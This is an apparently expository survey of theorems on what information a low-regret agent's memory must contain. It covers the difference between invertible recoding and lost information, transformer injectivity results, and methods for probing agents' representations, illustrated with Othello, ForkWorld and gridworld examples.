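Some of these results set a minimum on what a successful agent contains. Others also assume that the agent stores nothing unnecessary, so they specify the partition exactly.

| Result | Content it establishes | Minimum or exact |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | approximate transition probabilities, recoverable from the policy | minimum |
| Cifuentes | the same, for agents that act partly at random or cannot see the state | minimum |
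| Goyal and Yadav | a predictive model of observations | minimum |
| Nayebi, even-odds bets | distinctions between histories that reverse a confident bet | minimum |
| Nayebi, graded odds | approximate probabilities of the tested observations | minimum |
| Wentworth | the grouping of observations by posterior | exact, with minimal memory |
| Nayebi, agreement between memories | the grouping of histories by confident bets | exact, with minimal memory |

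The minimum can leave out facts about the environment even when performance is perfect. Nayebi gives an example of two environments in which the next state depends on a fair coin. In the first, the next state is the coin's result, whichever of two actions the agent takes. In the second, the second action reverses the result. Both actions lead to each state half the time in both environments, so the transition probabilities are identical. But if the agent takes the first action and state 1 follows, the second action would have led to state 1 in the first environment and to state 0 in the second. An agent can therefore have the complete transition table and still be unable to tell what would have happened if it had taken the other action.

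Minimality is a premise in both exact results. Wentworth justifies it on the grounds that storing information takes resources, and Nayebi stipulates it. Neither proves that training produces minimal memories. If a network stored the wallpaper's pattern as well as everything its goals required, neither exact result would apply to it, but the results about the minimum a memory must contain still would.

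## Why only lost information bears on the theorems

When researchers find that a network stores a board as "mine" and "yours", or a room as "ahead" and "to the right", they learn how it labels its situation. The necessity theorems concern the information that the labels carry. The argument that connects the two has four steps:

1. The conclusion of a necessity theorem concerns either the agent's partition (which histories share a code) or its policy.
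2. An invertible recoding changes neither of these, provided that the rest of the agent changes to match.
3. The discovery that an agent uses a relative frame is therefore no evidence for or against the theorems.
4. A loss of information can conflict with the theorems only if it removes a *tested distinction*, which is a difference between two states or histories that changes the best action for at least one goal in the evaluation.

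### Recoding the memory and its reader

The theorems about memory determine which histories must have different codes, and *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* explicitly leaves the choice of codes open. Richens and colleagues, like Cifuentes, instead recover transition probabilities from an agent's policy. Richens and colleagues note that their method works even when the agent's weights are private. The method doesn't use the agent's internal representations, so the coordinates of those representations cannot affect the result.

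The second step needs a short proof. Suppose an agent computes its memory M = f(h) from its history h, and chooses action a for goal g with probability π(a | M, g). Let R be any one-to-one map from the old codes to new ones. The recoded agent stores M′ = R(M), and its rule for choosing actions undoes the recoding first:

π′(a | M′, g) = π(a | R⁻¹(M′), g).

Because R is one-to-one, two histories share a new code exactly when they shared an old one, so the partition of histories is the same. After any history, the recoded agent chooses each action with the same probability as before. It therefore has the same regret on every goal, and anyone who queried it would recover the same transition probabilities. If the agent updates its memory one step at a time, the new update rule undoes the recoding, applies the old rule and recodes the result.

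The proof fails if only the memory changes. If someone swapped "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT's middle layers and left the later layers unchanged, the network would tend to predict the opponent's moves. The swap is invertible, but the policy would change because the later layers would still process the codes as if they had their old meanings.

A network may also have too few layers to undo a complicated recoding. This difficulty doesn't appear in the theorems, because they place no limit on how much an agent can compute. If it made an agent perform worse, the theorems would apply to that agent as they would to any other with the same regret.

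A researcher who knows only which coordinate frame an agent uses can't tell whether the agent meets a theorem's requirement. For example, a family of goals might require the agent to know where a landmark is on the map. An agent with an egocentric view meets that requirement if it has also kept its own position and heading, but may not if it has lost its heading.

### Which losses count

Even a difference that changes the best action may not matter to an agent that is only nearly optimal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must work out from experience which version of an environment they are in. It points out that such an agent can treat two versions alike if some action is good enough in both.

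For example, suppose a building has three doors. The quickest way out is the left door on some days and the right door on others, and a notice at the entrance shows which it is that day. The middle door always takes one step more than the quickest. A robot that may take one extra step can always use the middle door and forget the notice.

If the middle door is locked, no single choice is good enough on both kinds of day, and Yamin and colleagues prove that the robot's memory must then differ between the two kinds. Suppose choosing the wrong door lowers the value by at least 0.5, or at least 0.4 when discounted to the start. A robot that falls short of the best achievable value by at most 0.04 on each kind of day can choose the wrong door at most 10% of the time. It therefore chooses the left door at least 90% of the time on left-door days and at most 10% of the time on right-door days. Since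 its choice depends only on its memory and its goal, some set of memory codes must be at least 80 percentage points more likely on one kind of day than on the other.

This theorem requires the memory to separate the two kinds of day, but not to contain the transition probabilities. To show that someone could decode those probabilities too, Yamin and colleagues add goals whose values depend on one-step predictions and assume that the memory is sufficient to estimate those values. The information the memory must contain therefore depends on the goals here too.

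### A bet on colour

In the coin-toss version of Othello, the toss decides whether to swap all the colours, so White moves first in half of the games. This version shows the difference between changing a frame and losing a tested distinction. Suppose the agent sees the result of the toss before its first move, and from then on sees only the relative board.

In two games the players choose the same squares, but the agent is Black in one and White in the other. The display is the same in both games at every turn. An agent that keeps the relative board but forgets its colour therefore has the same memory in both. If its only goal is to win, and its opponent plays the same way with either colour, it doesn't need to know which game it is in.

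Now the agent must bet on whether the next disc it places will be black. The right answer is certain to be "yes" in one game and "no" in the other, so an agent that knew its colour would win every time. The forgetful agent, like the robot that forgot its column, must bet "yes" with the same probability x in both games. Its regret is therefore 1 − x in the first and x in the second, which averages ½ for any x.

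Nayebi's bound for merged histories gives the same figure. The two histories lie at opposite extremes, every pair shares a code, and every test separates the pair, so the bound approaches ½ as the margin approaches its maximum, and no memory that merges the two games can do better.

| What the agent remembers | Regret when the goal is to win | Average regret on the colour bet |
|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white board and its own colour | 0 | 0 |
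| Relative board and its own colour | 0 | 0 |
| Relative board only | 0 | ½ |

*The lowest regret that each memory allows.*

Two of these agents use the relative frame, but only the one that forgot its colour loses bets. So we can't tell from the word "relative" alone whether an agent has kept the context variable.

An agent can forget information and still have low average regret. If only one task in twenty is a colour bet and the agent is perfect at the rest, its average regret is 0.025. If the coin is biased so that the agent is Black in nine games out of ten, it can always bet "yes" and have an average regret of only 0.1 over the games it plays. When one answer is nearly always right, an agent can score well by always giving that answer, without representing anything. Nayebi excludes such evaluations by assuming that confident "yes" and confident "no" answers both occur with some minimum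 frequency.

### Four possible findings

Researchers who compare an agent's representation with its performance may find any of the following.

| Finding | What it implies |
|---|---|
| The agent uses another frame but has kept the full state | Nothing for or against the theorems |
| The agent has lost a distinction that no goal tests | No conflict, since the theorems do not require that distinction |
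| The agent has lost a tested distinction and performs worse | The result the theorems predict |
| The agent has lost a tested distinction and performs as well as before | A premise fails, or the agent gets the information from somewhere else |

An experiment by Yamin and colleagues shows a tested loss together with poor performance. Their environment, ForkWorld, is a corridor that forks into an upper and a lower arm, with a destination at the end of each. The agent always knows its position and which destination it must reach. In one version, the actions "up" and "down" have their normal effects, and in the other their effects are swapped. The agent can find out which version it is in only by trying one of these actions. A fixed rule that uses only the position and the destination succeeds in at most half of the cases.

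An agent without memory succeeded every time when it received the version as an input. Without that input, the same kind of agent succeeded 19% of the time, and a probe of its activations at the fork identified the version no better than chance.

Lost information explains only part of this failure, because an agent that always chose one arm would have succeeded half the time. Yamin and colleagues attribute the rest to training, in which the same view of the fork required opposite moves in the two versions, so the agent never settled on either move and often hesitated at the fork or went back down the corridor.

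Poor performance alone doesn't show that an agent has lost information, so researchers need separate evidence of a loss before they can blame it for a failure. The agents with memory succeeded in 75% to 88% of cases, although a probe identified the version with 97% to 100% accuracy once they had tried an arm and returned to the fork. One agent with recurrent memory received the version as an input and still succeeded only 78% of the time.

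The last finding in the table, a tested loss of information with no effect on performance, would only appear to refute the theorems. They have been proved, so an agent that met all their premises could not behave this way. Researchers who found such an agent would have to work out which premise fails or where else the agent gets the information.

An agent may get the information it lacks from its next observation. When the ForkWorld agents first reached the fork, the probe was at chance for all of them, with or without memory, because nothing in the corridor reveals the version. An agent can still reach its destination by trying an arm, seeing which way it moves and turning back if necessary. It can therefore have a perfect success rate without a distinction that changes the best move. But Yamin and colleagues' theorem measures the agent against the best achievable value in each version,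 and every step lowers the value an agent achieves, so an agent that has to guess at the first visit falls short by more than the theorem allows.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took this idea furthest. Richens and colleagues recount his proposal that the world is its own best model, so an agent can sense what it needs when it needs it. That is a good strategy in some settings, and the theorems about memory don't rule it out. Wentworth's theorem assumes that the agent must store early information until it decides, and Nayebi compares only histories that end in the same observation. If the Othello display showed the agent's colour when it had to bet, the agent could forget the colour and still bet just as well.

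The information may also be in a part of the agent that the researchers didn't examine. A transformer such as Othello-GPT can use the activations for every earlier move, so two games with similar activations for the latest move may still differ in the earlier ones. In the five-cell row, a motor that follows a magnet at the goal can supply the side that the agent's memory lacks.

Otherwise, the evaluation may be the reason. The bets that depend on the distinction may be too rare to affect the average, one answer may nearly always be right, or some action, such as choosing the middle door, may be good enough in both cases.

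### The "win" button

The writer Gwern Branwen raised an objection in the comments on Nanda's blog post about Othello-GPT. Gwern expects that an agent trained only to win will discard everything about the board that doesn't affect its reward. As an extreme case, Gwern imagines a version of Othello with a "win" button available on the first turn. The best agent presses it and needs to learn nothing else about the game.

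This is correct and consistent with the theorems. The agent has one goal, and the same action achieves it in every game, so the test doesn't require its memory to preserve any distinctions. But an agent that had to win without the button, or finish with a disc of its own in a chosen corner, would fail if it knew only how to press the button. Richens and colleagues require competence over a large family of such goals. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false if pressing the button ends the game for good.

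Gwern's second example is chess endgame databases, which give perfect play but contain no recognizable chess concepts. These databases typically record the result of each position rather than a model of the game. A program that uses one must still apply the rules to find which positions its moves lead to, so the program supplies the transition model that the database lacks. Even a table that listed the best move directly would serve only the goal of winning. If it also listed the best moves for enough other goals, someone could work out the rules from the table, as Richens and colleagues do from a policy. The lack of recognizable concepts doesn't matter here, because the theorems don't require information to be in a form that people find natural.

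The objection does limit what the theorems can show about specialized agents. Superhuman play at one game doesn't establish competence over a diverse family of goals, so the theorems don't imply that a strong player has a full model of its game. Showing that it does would require evidence about what the player can do besides winning.

### Could any finding count against the theorems?

As mathematical results, the theorems cannot be falsified by experiment. An untested loss of information does not count against them, and a tested loss with good performance shows only that a premise fails. But an experiment could refute the claim that a particular agent contains certain information because it performs well on certain goals.

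To test such a claim, researchers have to choose the goals before they examine the agent. Suppose they choose a set of bets with a margin of 0.25 and measure an average regret of 0.02. By Nayebi's bound, if they draw a pair of histories and a bet at random, there is at most a 6% chance that the bet separates the histories and the agent merges them. If they found a 20% chance instead, the regret should have been at least 0.067, so they would know that they had misidentified the agent's memory or that one of their assumptions was wrong.

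Researchers can also make predictions from a loss of information that they haven't yet tested. If they conclude that an Othello player has forgotten its colour, they can predict that its regret on bets about its colour will average ½ over matched pairs of games. If the player then won nearly every bet without any new clue to its colour, their conclusion would be wrong.

The objection is stronger against the slogan that capable agents must contain world models. That slogan predicts little until someone specifies the goals, because anyone who waits to see what an agent has lost before deciding which distinctions count as tested can explain away any result. Richens and colleagues do specify the goals, and their proof needs only a small, explicit subset of them. In a simple environment, researchers could give an agent exactly that subset.

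### More information than the goals require

An Othello player whose only goal is winning might still remember which colour it is playing. The exact results would not apply to it, just as they would not apply to a network that stores the wallpaper's pattern, but it would not conflict with any minimum. Another player with an equally good record might have forgotten its colour, and then no invertible recoding could convert one player's memory into the other's.

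Gwern argues that knowledge of the irrelevant parts of the board is wasteful and that training to maximize reward will tend to eliminate it. Another commenter doubted that training goes far enough in practice, because developers usually stop before a network has converged. The commenter also pointed out that networks with different internals can implement the same optimal policy, some using a world model and others using rules of thumb.

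Gwern largely accepted the first point for large general-purpose models. A language model controlling a robot would probably keep most of its irrelevant knowledge, but a smaller model distilled from it for speed might lose much more. They disagree about what training produces, which the theorems don't determine. If Gwern is right, trained agents come close to minimality and the exact results describe them well, but if surplus information usually survives, only the minimum requirements apply.

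### What a frame can be evidence for

An agent's frame may still be evidence of how the agent was trained. In Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's experiments, for example, the frame depended on both the task and the available actions. But inferring training from the frame is uncertain, because different goals can favour the same frame. "Mine" and "yours" suit a network that predicts legal moves, but would also suit one that plays to win.

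The frame can also affect how easily an agent learns and how well it generalizes, so it may determine whether the agent meets a theorem's premises. Suppose two agents train for the same length of time, one with map coordinates and the other with egocentric views, and only the first reaches low regret over a wide family of goals. The theorems then imply that the first agent must contain at least certain information, but they may imply almost nothing about the second. If longer training brought the second agent to the same low regret, it would have to contain that information too, and it could do so in its egocentric frame.

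## When strict invertibility is too weak a test, and how to test for loss

A representation loses information under the strict definition only if two states that can occur share exactly the same code. The strongest objection to the distinction between recoding and loss is that two such states may never share a code in a modern network. A raw list of Othello moves determines the board, and so does a copy of the board encrypted with a public key, because someone with unlimited time could encrypt every possible board until one matched. An agent that stored either would count as having kept the full state, even if it could not use what it had stored.

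### Different texts, different activations

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves the objection for transformer language models that process a text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. With probability one, any two different texts produce different activations at the last token, which means the map from texts to these activations is *injective*.

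The proof fixes two different texts and considers how the distance between their activations depends on the network's weights. If the network's components are smooth enough, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, much as a polynomial is either zero everywhere or has only isolated roots. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that gives the texts different activations. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving both texts the same activations. They also show that gradient descent, the usual training method, does not map a region of weights with volume to a set without any, so the result still holds after any finite number of training steps.

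The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum text length, step sizes between 0 and 1, and initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution. It can fail if someone gives two tokens identical embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them at the input) or if the network rounds its activations.

Experiments on six language models were consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared all of the roughly 5 billion pairs among 100,000 texts and found no two texts with the same last-token activations. They then took the ten texts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. Again they found no match.

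Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that recovers a text by trying tokens at each position until the network reproduces the recorded activations. It recovered all 100 test texts, each 20 tokens long, from the activations of the language model GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the activations at every position in a layer. In principle, the activations at the last position alone determine the text, but the researchers leave an efficient way of recovering it from them to future work.

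They conclude that probes do not fail because information is missing. If so, when the input determines the state, nobody could find a lost distinction between states in such a network. But the theorem also covers untrained networks, so injectivity is not evidence that a network has learned anything.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) had made a similar point about the language model BERT. If every sentence produces different activations, a sentence's activations contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would then reveal only facts about language, not about BERT.

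### The dispute over deterministic networks

Researchers had already encountered this difficulty in simpler networks. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that a network's layers lose information about their inputs during training. Saxe and colleagues questioned whether this compression helps networks generalize. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes their counterexample, a linear network that generalized without compression.

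Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that both groups' measurements depended on an approximation, which sorted activations into bins and treated all the values in a bin as equal. In a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions, such as tanh, the exact information a layer contains about the input is infinite if the inputs are continuous. If the inputs come from a finite set, it equals their entropy for almost all weights. The 2017 network had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so every layer contained log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits throughout training. As Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins narrower, the measured curves approached this constant.

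*A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) points out that the problem would remain even if researchers could estimate information perfectly. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that two common activation functions, ReLU and step functions, are exceptions. A ReLU, for example, replaces every negative number with zero, so it can give different inputs exactly the same output.

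The binned curves still reflected a real change, since activations for inputs of the same class had moved closer together. To measure this clustering in bits, Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to every hidden unit. In their smallest example, a single tanh unit receives −3, −1, 1 or 3, and the first three belong to one class. If the inputs are equally likely and the unit's outputs are far apart, the output carries 2 bits. If the first three outputs move so close together that noise hides their differences, the output carries only the class, which is 0.81 bits. Without noise, it would carry 2 bits however close those three outputs came.

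A little noise did not disrupt the networks. On a test of handwritten digits, they made an average of 50 errors without noise, 50 at a noise level of 0.05, 51 at 0.1 and about 2,200 at 0.5. Goldfeld and colleagues required the noise to be part of the network's operation. If researchers add noise only while measuring, the number of bits they find depends on the noise level they choose.

### A signal compared with its noise

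When a normally distributed variable has variance σ² and independent normal noise has variance ν², their sum carries

I = ½ log₂(1 + σ²/ν²)

bits about the variable. At one hundredth of the noise variance, the variable carries about 0.007 bits. At one hundred times the noise variance, it carries about 3.3.

Suppose the agent in the coin-toss version of Othello stores its colour as +0.1 for Black and −0.1 for White, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 disturbs this number before the agent reads it. The two codes are different, so by the strict definition the stored number keeps all the information about colour. But the agent can do no better than guess from the sign, so it loses 46% of its bets on colour, only slightly fewer than the 50% it would lose if it had forgotten its colour. If it stored +10 and −10 instead, it would almost never lose a bet with the same noise.

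Invertible recodings can matter when there is noise. The earlier proof assumed that the new code reaches the rest of the agent intact. Multiplying the code by 100 is invertible, but it makes the signal larger relative to any noise that enters afterward, and undoing the multiplication cannot remove that noise. If the noise enters before the multiplication, the signal and the noise grow equally and nothing changes. Some recodings are harmless in either case. For instance, when every coordinate has equal, independent normal noise, a rotation leaves all the codes just as easy to tell apart.

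Rounding has a similar effect and can make the choice of frame important. If an agent stores a landmark's bearing to the nearest 10 degrees, the error in the landmark's sideways position is at most about 0.09 steps at a distance of 1 step, but up to 4.4 steps at a distance of 50. Rounding map coordinates to the nearest step gives the same maximum error at every distance.

Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the injectivity result to individual layers and tested the effect of rounding. No two sampled texts collided at the models' normal precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. When activations were rounded to 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, but a model with rounded weights can still produce finely graded activations.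 Rounding the activations themselves merges nearby values.

The safe amount of rounding depends on m, the smallest distance between any two codes. If every code moves by less than m/2, no two can meet, while a movement of m/2 is enough for the closest two to meet halfway. Rounding each of d activations to a multiple of δ moves a code by at most √d × δ/2, so collisions are impossible if

δ < m/√d.

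In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 activations per token, Nikolaou and colleagues found a smallest distance of 0.620. Rounding to steps finer than about 0.0097 would therefore keep all their texts separate. Coarser steps might work too, because the bound covers the worst case.

### Information that a limited decoder can use

Noise does not explain what is wrong with the encrypted board, which may be perfectly legible and still useless. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore count only what a limited decoder can extract. They first choose a family V of permitted decoders, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about Y given X is the lowest average penalty that any decoder f in the family can achieve:

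H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)],

where f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the true value y after seeing x. The *usable information* is the reduction in uncertainty that X brings,

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X),

where ∅ means that the decoder sees nothing. If the family includes every possible decoder, usable information is the same as Shannon's.

Xu and colleagues use encryption as an example. A message and its encrypted form contain the same Shannon information about the message's subject, but an ordinary reader can predict the subject from the message and not from its encrypted form. Decryption therefore increases usable information, although by the data-processing inequality no computation can increase Shannon information.

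An invertible recoding can change how much information a linear probe can use. In Othello, a disc's colour is the product of its relative label r and the side to move s, each coded as +1 or −1. If all four combinations are equally likely, a linear probe's best prediction from r and s is 50% for each colour, so the usable information about colour is 0 bits. Adding the product r × s to the code raises it to 1 bit. The longer code is an invertible recoding of the shorter one, and both contain 1 bit of Shannon information about the colour.

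Other recodings leave usable information unchanged because a permitted decoder can undo them. A linear probe can absorb any invertible matrix or constant shift into its weights, so a strict change of basis does not affect what it can decode. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) relies on this property to compare how networks encode information as well as what they encode.

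Badger (2026) shows in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* that whether language models are invertible depends on the definition. Badger agrees that they are invertible if this means only that each text in a finite collection has its own activations. Badger's stricter definition requires that someone can find a working decoder within a fixed limit of about 24 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip.

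Badger trained decoders to reconstruct 512-token texts from the activations at the last token. They recovered 5.0% of the tokens from a transformer trained to predict the next token, 4.7% from an untrained one, and 33.5% from an *autoencoder*, a network trained to reproduce its input. From a Llama model with about a billion parameters, they recovered 34.8% of the tokens in 16-token texts but only 5.3% in 512-token texts. These results are consistent with the injectivity theorem, because distinct activations may still be very hard to decode.

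For an agent, the most relevant decoder is the part that chooses its actions. If an agent wins nearly every bet on colour, that part must be decoding colour successfully. The agent couldn't perform this well if its only record of colour were encrypted and it couldn't read it. The necessity theorems are therefore somewhat informative even for injective networks, because low regret shows that the agent extracts the tested distinctions.

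### When memory is limited

The theorems about memory become trivial if an agent can store its whole history exactly and without penalty. Nayebi's bound on regret, for example, depends on how often two histories share a memory. If no two do, the bound is zero, which is compatible with both perfect play and complete failure. The bound is more informative for an agent that has to merge some histories.

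Suppose the parcel robot has only one bit of memory for its three clues, so it must merge two of them. The clues are equally likely and put the probability of the north room at 90%, 60% and 20%. The two games are also equally likely. One has equal payoffs, and the other pays 3 coins for the south room.

| Clues that share a code | Average loss, in coins |
|---|---|
| 60% and 20% | 0.033 |
| 90% and 60% | 0.1 |
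| 90% and 20% | 0.2 |

The robot should therefore merge the 60% and 20% clues. If it played only the game with equal payoffs, it should merge the 90% and 60% clues instead, which would not lower its expected payoff. The limit forces the robot to lose a distinction, and its goals determine which loss lowers the expected payoff least. Swapping the names of the two codes still has no effect. But if a memory limits precision instead of the number of codes, the choice of frame can affect the loss, as it does for a rounded bearing.

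Badger's experiments with *memory models*, in which an encoder replaces each stretch of 256 tokens with one list of activations, have a similar limit. As with the games in Wentworth's theorem, nobody can predict which tokens will matter later, so Badger argues that the list should preserve nearly all of them.

Training on next-token prediction alone did not produce such a memory. The model copied earlier text with 43.7% accuracy, about the same as its 43.2% accuracy at predicting ordinary text. Training on both prediction and copying raised copying accuracy to 86.1%, while prediction accuracy fell only to 42.1%. The limit alone did not make the model store the details, which it learned to do only when its training required them.

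### Fixing the question

These difficulties suggest a test for loss in seven steps:

1. Define the state variables and the states that occur.
2. List the context that the agent has.
3. Decode the state with several kinds of probe.
4. Check how much of the result comes from the probes.
5. Search for different states with nearly the same code.
6. Alter the code and observe the agent's actions.
7. Change the goal without providing new observations.

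In coin-toss Othello, researchers might ask whether an agent that saw the toss before its first move still remembers its colour. They have to include both results of the toss in the data. If Black always moved first, the number of discs would usually reveal the agent's colour, and a probe could succeed even if the agent had forgotten the toss. The answer will hold only for the states in the data and the frequencies with which they occur there.

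The list of context should contain only what the agent can use at that moment, such as the relative board on its display. A decoder that also received the simulator's record of the toss would show nothing about the agent's memory. Researchers should also check that the full history determines the variable, because otherwise no memory could recover it.

### Probes and their controls

A probe gives a lower bound on information. Pimentel and colleagues write it as

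I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R),

where T is the variable, R the representation and H_q(T|R) the probe's average penalty. If colour has an entropy of 1 bit and the penalty, measured on new games, is 0.3 bits, the activations contain about 0.7 bits or more about colour, apart from sampling error. A probe that does no better than chance gives a lower bound of zero, which is always true. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the most accurate probe available. Simpler probes are still useful for finding out what form the information takes, as when linear probes failed on Othello colours and non-linear ones succeeded.

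Researchers can measure how much a decoder misses by testing it on representations known to contain the information. When Badger trained a new decoder on a frozen autoencoder, the decoder recovered 33.5% of the tokens, compared with 43.3% for a decoder and autoencoder trained together. The new decoder therefore found most of the information available in that case, but a new decoder may do worse on activations that were not trained to be easy to decode.

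A flexible probe may also learn the task for itself. To measure this risk, Hewitt and Liang (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019) give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. They define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this *control task*. In tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than non-linear ones of similar accuracy. When selectivity is low, researchers cannot tell whether the probe has used the structure they care about (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

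Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalizes memorization, which is part of knowing a language. They also see no difference in principle between learning a task from a representation and finding that the representation contains the answer. They instead apply a *control function*, which removes part of the representation, and measure how much information is lost. Using a control function that kept only each word's identity, they found that BERT's activations provided more information about parts of speech than a standard set of word vectors in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, BERT's advantage was at most 12%.

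*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions another assumption, that success with random labels must come entirely from the probe. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% with random labels, which would make it the least selective probe tested, but another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for further checks, but it does not prove the information is absent.

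A good control targets the shortcut a probe is most likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's reasoning will lead to success when transplanted. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing a state's position in the reasoning. To rule this out, one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperform this control. A similar control for the side to move in ordinary Othello would compare games after the same number of moves, so that the side to move could differ only because of passes.

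For coin-toss Othello, the natural control is a probe that receives only the agent's current context. If this probe predicts colour as well as the probe of the memory does, the researchers can't detect any information that the memory has added.

### Pairs that nearly share a code

Researchers can also look directly for different states with the same code. Von Strauss checks for exact collisions, measures how far each text's activations are from their nearest neighbour, and counts pairs closer than 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻².

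If two different states produce exactly the same representation in the same context, this proves that information has been lost at the point where researchers measured. Finding no such collision proves little, because even billions of pairs are a tiny share of the possible ones. Deliberately chosen pairs are more informative than random ones. For example, in coin-toss Othello, researchers can play the same squares twice with opposite toss results and compare the agent's memories after each move.

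A near-collision matters only if the difference between the two memories is small compared with the noise, or too small for the rest of the agent to use. A large distance can mislead, because the memories may differ in details unrelated to the state. Researchers should therefore also compare the pair's distance with the distances between memories of different histories that lead to the same state.

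### Changing the code

Researchers can test whether the agent uses a distinction by replacing the part of the code that seems to represent colour with the corresponding part from the matched game. If the agent then changes its bet, that part of the code affects its choice.

This test can succeed too easily. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study interventions meant to show that a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers train a one-to-one map that rearranges the network's activations, then swap selected parts of the rearranged activations between runs. The paper proves, under a few assumptions, that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm that solves the same task. One assumption is that the layers are injective, which is the same property that makes strict loss almost impossible. Injectivity therefore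 also makes these interventions uninformative when the map is unrestricted.

In one experiment, the algorithm identified which of two people in a sentence receives an object. With flexible maps, the swaps gave the predicted result every time, even in language models with random weights that could not do the task. Linear maps gave near-perfect results only in the fully trained model. Researchers should therefore choose a simple family of maps in advance, test it on new cases and repeat the test on an untrained network.

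If changing the code has no effect, the agent may ignore colour or may have another copy of it elsewhere. To rule out other copies, researchers need to examine every route by which earlier observations can affect the action. In a recurrent network, this means everything the network carries to the next step. In a transformer that reprocesses its whole history, it means all the positions in a layer together. Researchers also need to examine notes and other records outside the network.

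A layer can also lose information that the agent as a whole retains. The last layer may keep only the chosen action because the decision is already complete, while an earlier layer still contains the colour. If the agent processes its history again for the next decision, it can recover the colour from that earlier layer.

### Changing the goal

In the last step, researchers give the agent a goal that depends on the distinction, but no new clue about it. In coin-toss Othello, they can interrupt the game and ask the agent to bet on its own colour. If it wins nearly every bet over matched pairs of games, it has kept the information in a form it can use.

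If the agent wins only half its bets, it may have forgotten its colour or may never have learned to use it for betting. To find out which, researchers can freeze the part of the agent that forms its memory and train only the part that chooses the bet. This part learns to interpret the memory from feedback in the training games, and researchers then test it on games with new coin tosses. If it succeeds, the frozen memory contained the colour. If researchers try several kinds of bet-choosing part and all of them repeatedly fail, that is evidence that the colour was lost, though the memory may still hold it in a form that none of them can decode.

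Freezing the memory is essential because an agent that retrained completely could start to record its colour, and its success would then not be evidence about the original memory. The missing fact must also vary between games, because an agent that always played Black would learn the right bet from feedback alone.

Badger found that a decoder can fail to use information that is present. Memories from a frozen autoencoder contained nearly all of the original text, but at first they did not help a decoder learn to copy it. The decoder succeeded only after it was trained on the memories with the tokens hidden, possibly because predicting from the visible tokens had been easier to learn than using the memories. The same training did not work with memories from an encoder trained only to predict the next token.

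## What trained agents keep and what they lose

The agents in Richens and colleagues' 20-state experiment had already learned an explicit transition model, so the results couldn't show whether an agent acquires one when its training doesn't require one. Other experiments have looked for dynamics inside agents that learn only how valuable each action is. Researchers have also measured which hidden facts an agent's memory contains and which parts of a board its activations represent.

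### Dynamics inside action-values

Many agents learn an action-value Q(s, a, g) for each state, action and goal, which estimates the total discounted reward that will follow. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, recover an agent's transition model from these numbers. Accurate action-values satisfy

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r_g(s′) + γV_g(s′)], summing over the possible next states s′,

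where r_g(s′) is the reward for reaching s′ and V_g(s′) is the value of continuing from there. Ordinary learning takes the environment's transition probabilities P as given and searches for values that fit. The recovery method, *P-learning*, takes the agent's values, policy and rewards as given and searches for transition probabilities that fit.

With a single goal, more than one model may give correct values. In the five-cell row with the goal in the middle, a model that sent every move to the mirror-image cell still gave correct values. Adding a second goal removes the ambiguity.

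| Cell that a move leads to | Goal in cell 3 | Goal in cell 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

*Value of a move that leads to each cell, with a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9.*

If an agent values moving right from cell 1 at 0.90 when the goal is cell 3, the move could lead to cell 2 or cell 4. If it values the same move at 0.73 when the goal is cell 5, the move must lead to cell 2. The second goal is enough by itself to identify the destination, because it gives every cell a different value. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment with finitely many states, one goal is enough for almost every reward function. The exceptions include ordinary goals such as reaching the middle cell.

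The problem is harder when a move's outcome is random, because each value is then an average over the possible outcomes. Suppose a move can end in cell 3, 4 or 5, and its value is 0.905 when the goal is cell 5. The move could lead to cells 3 and 5 with equal probability, or to cell 4 with 95% probability and cell 5 with 5% probability. If the goal is cell 3 instead, the value is 0.905 in the first case and about 0.896 in the second. The values for both goals, together with the fact that probabilities sum to 1, determine all three probabilities. But the values in the two cases are close, so a slight error in the agent's values could produce a large error in the recovered probabilities.

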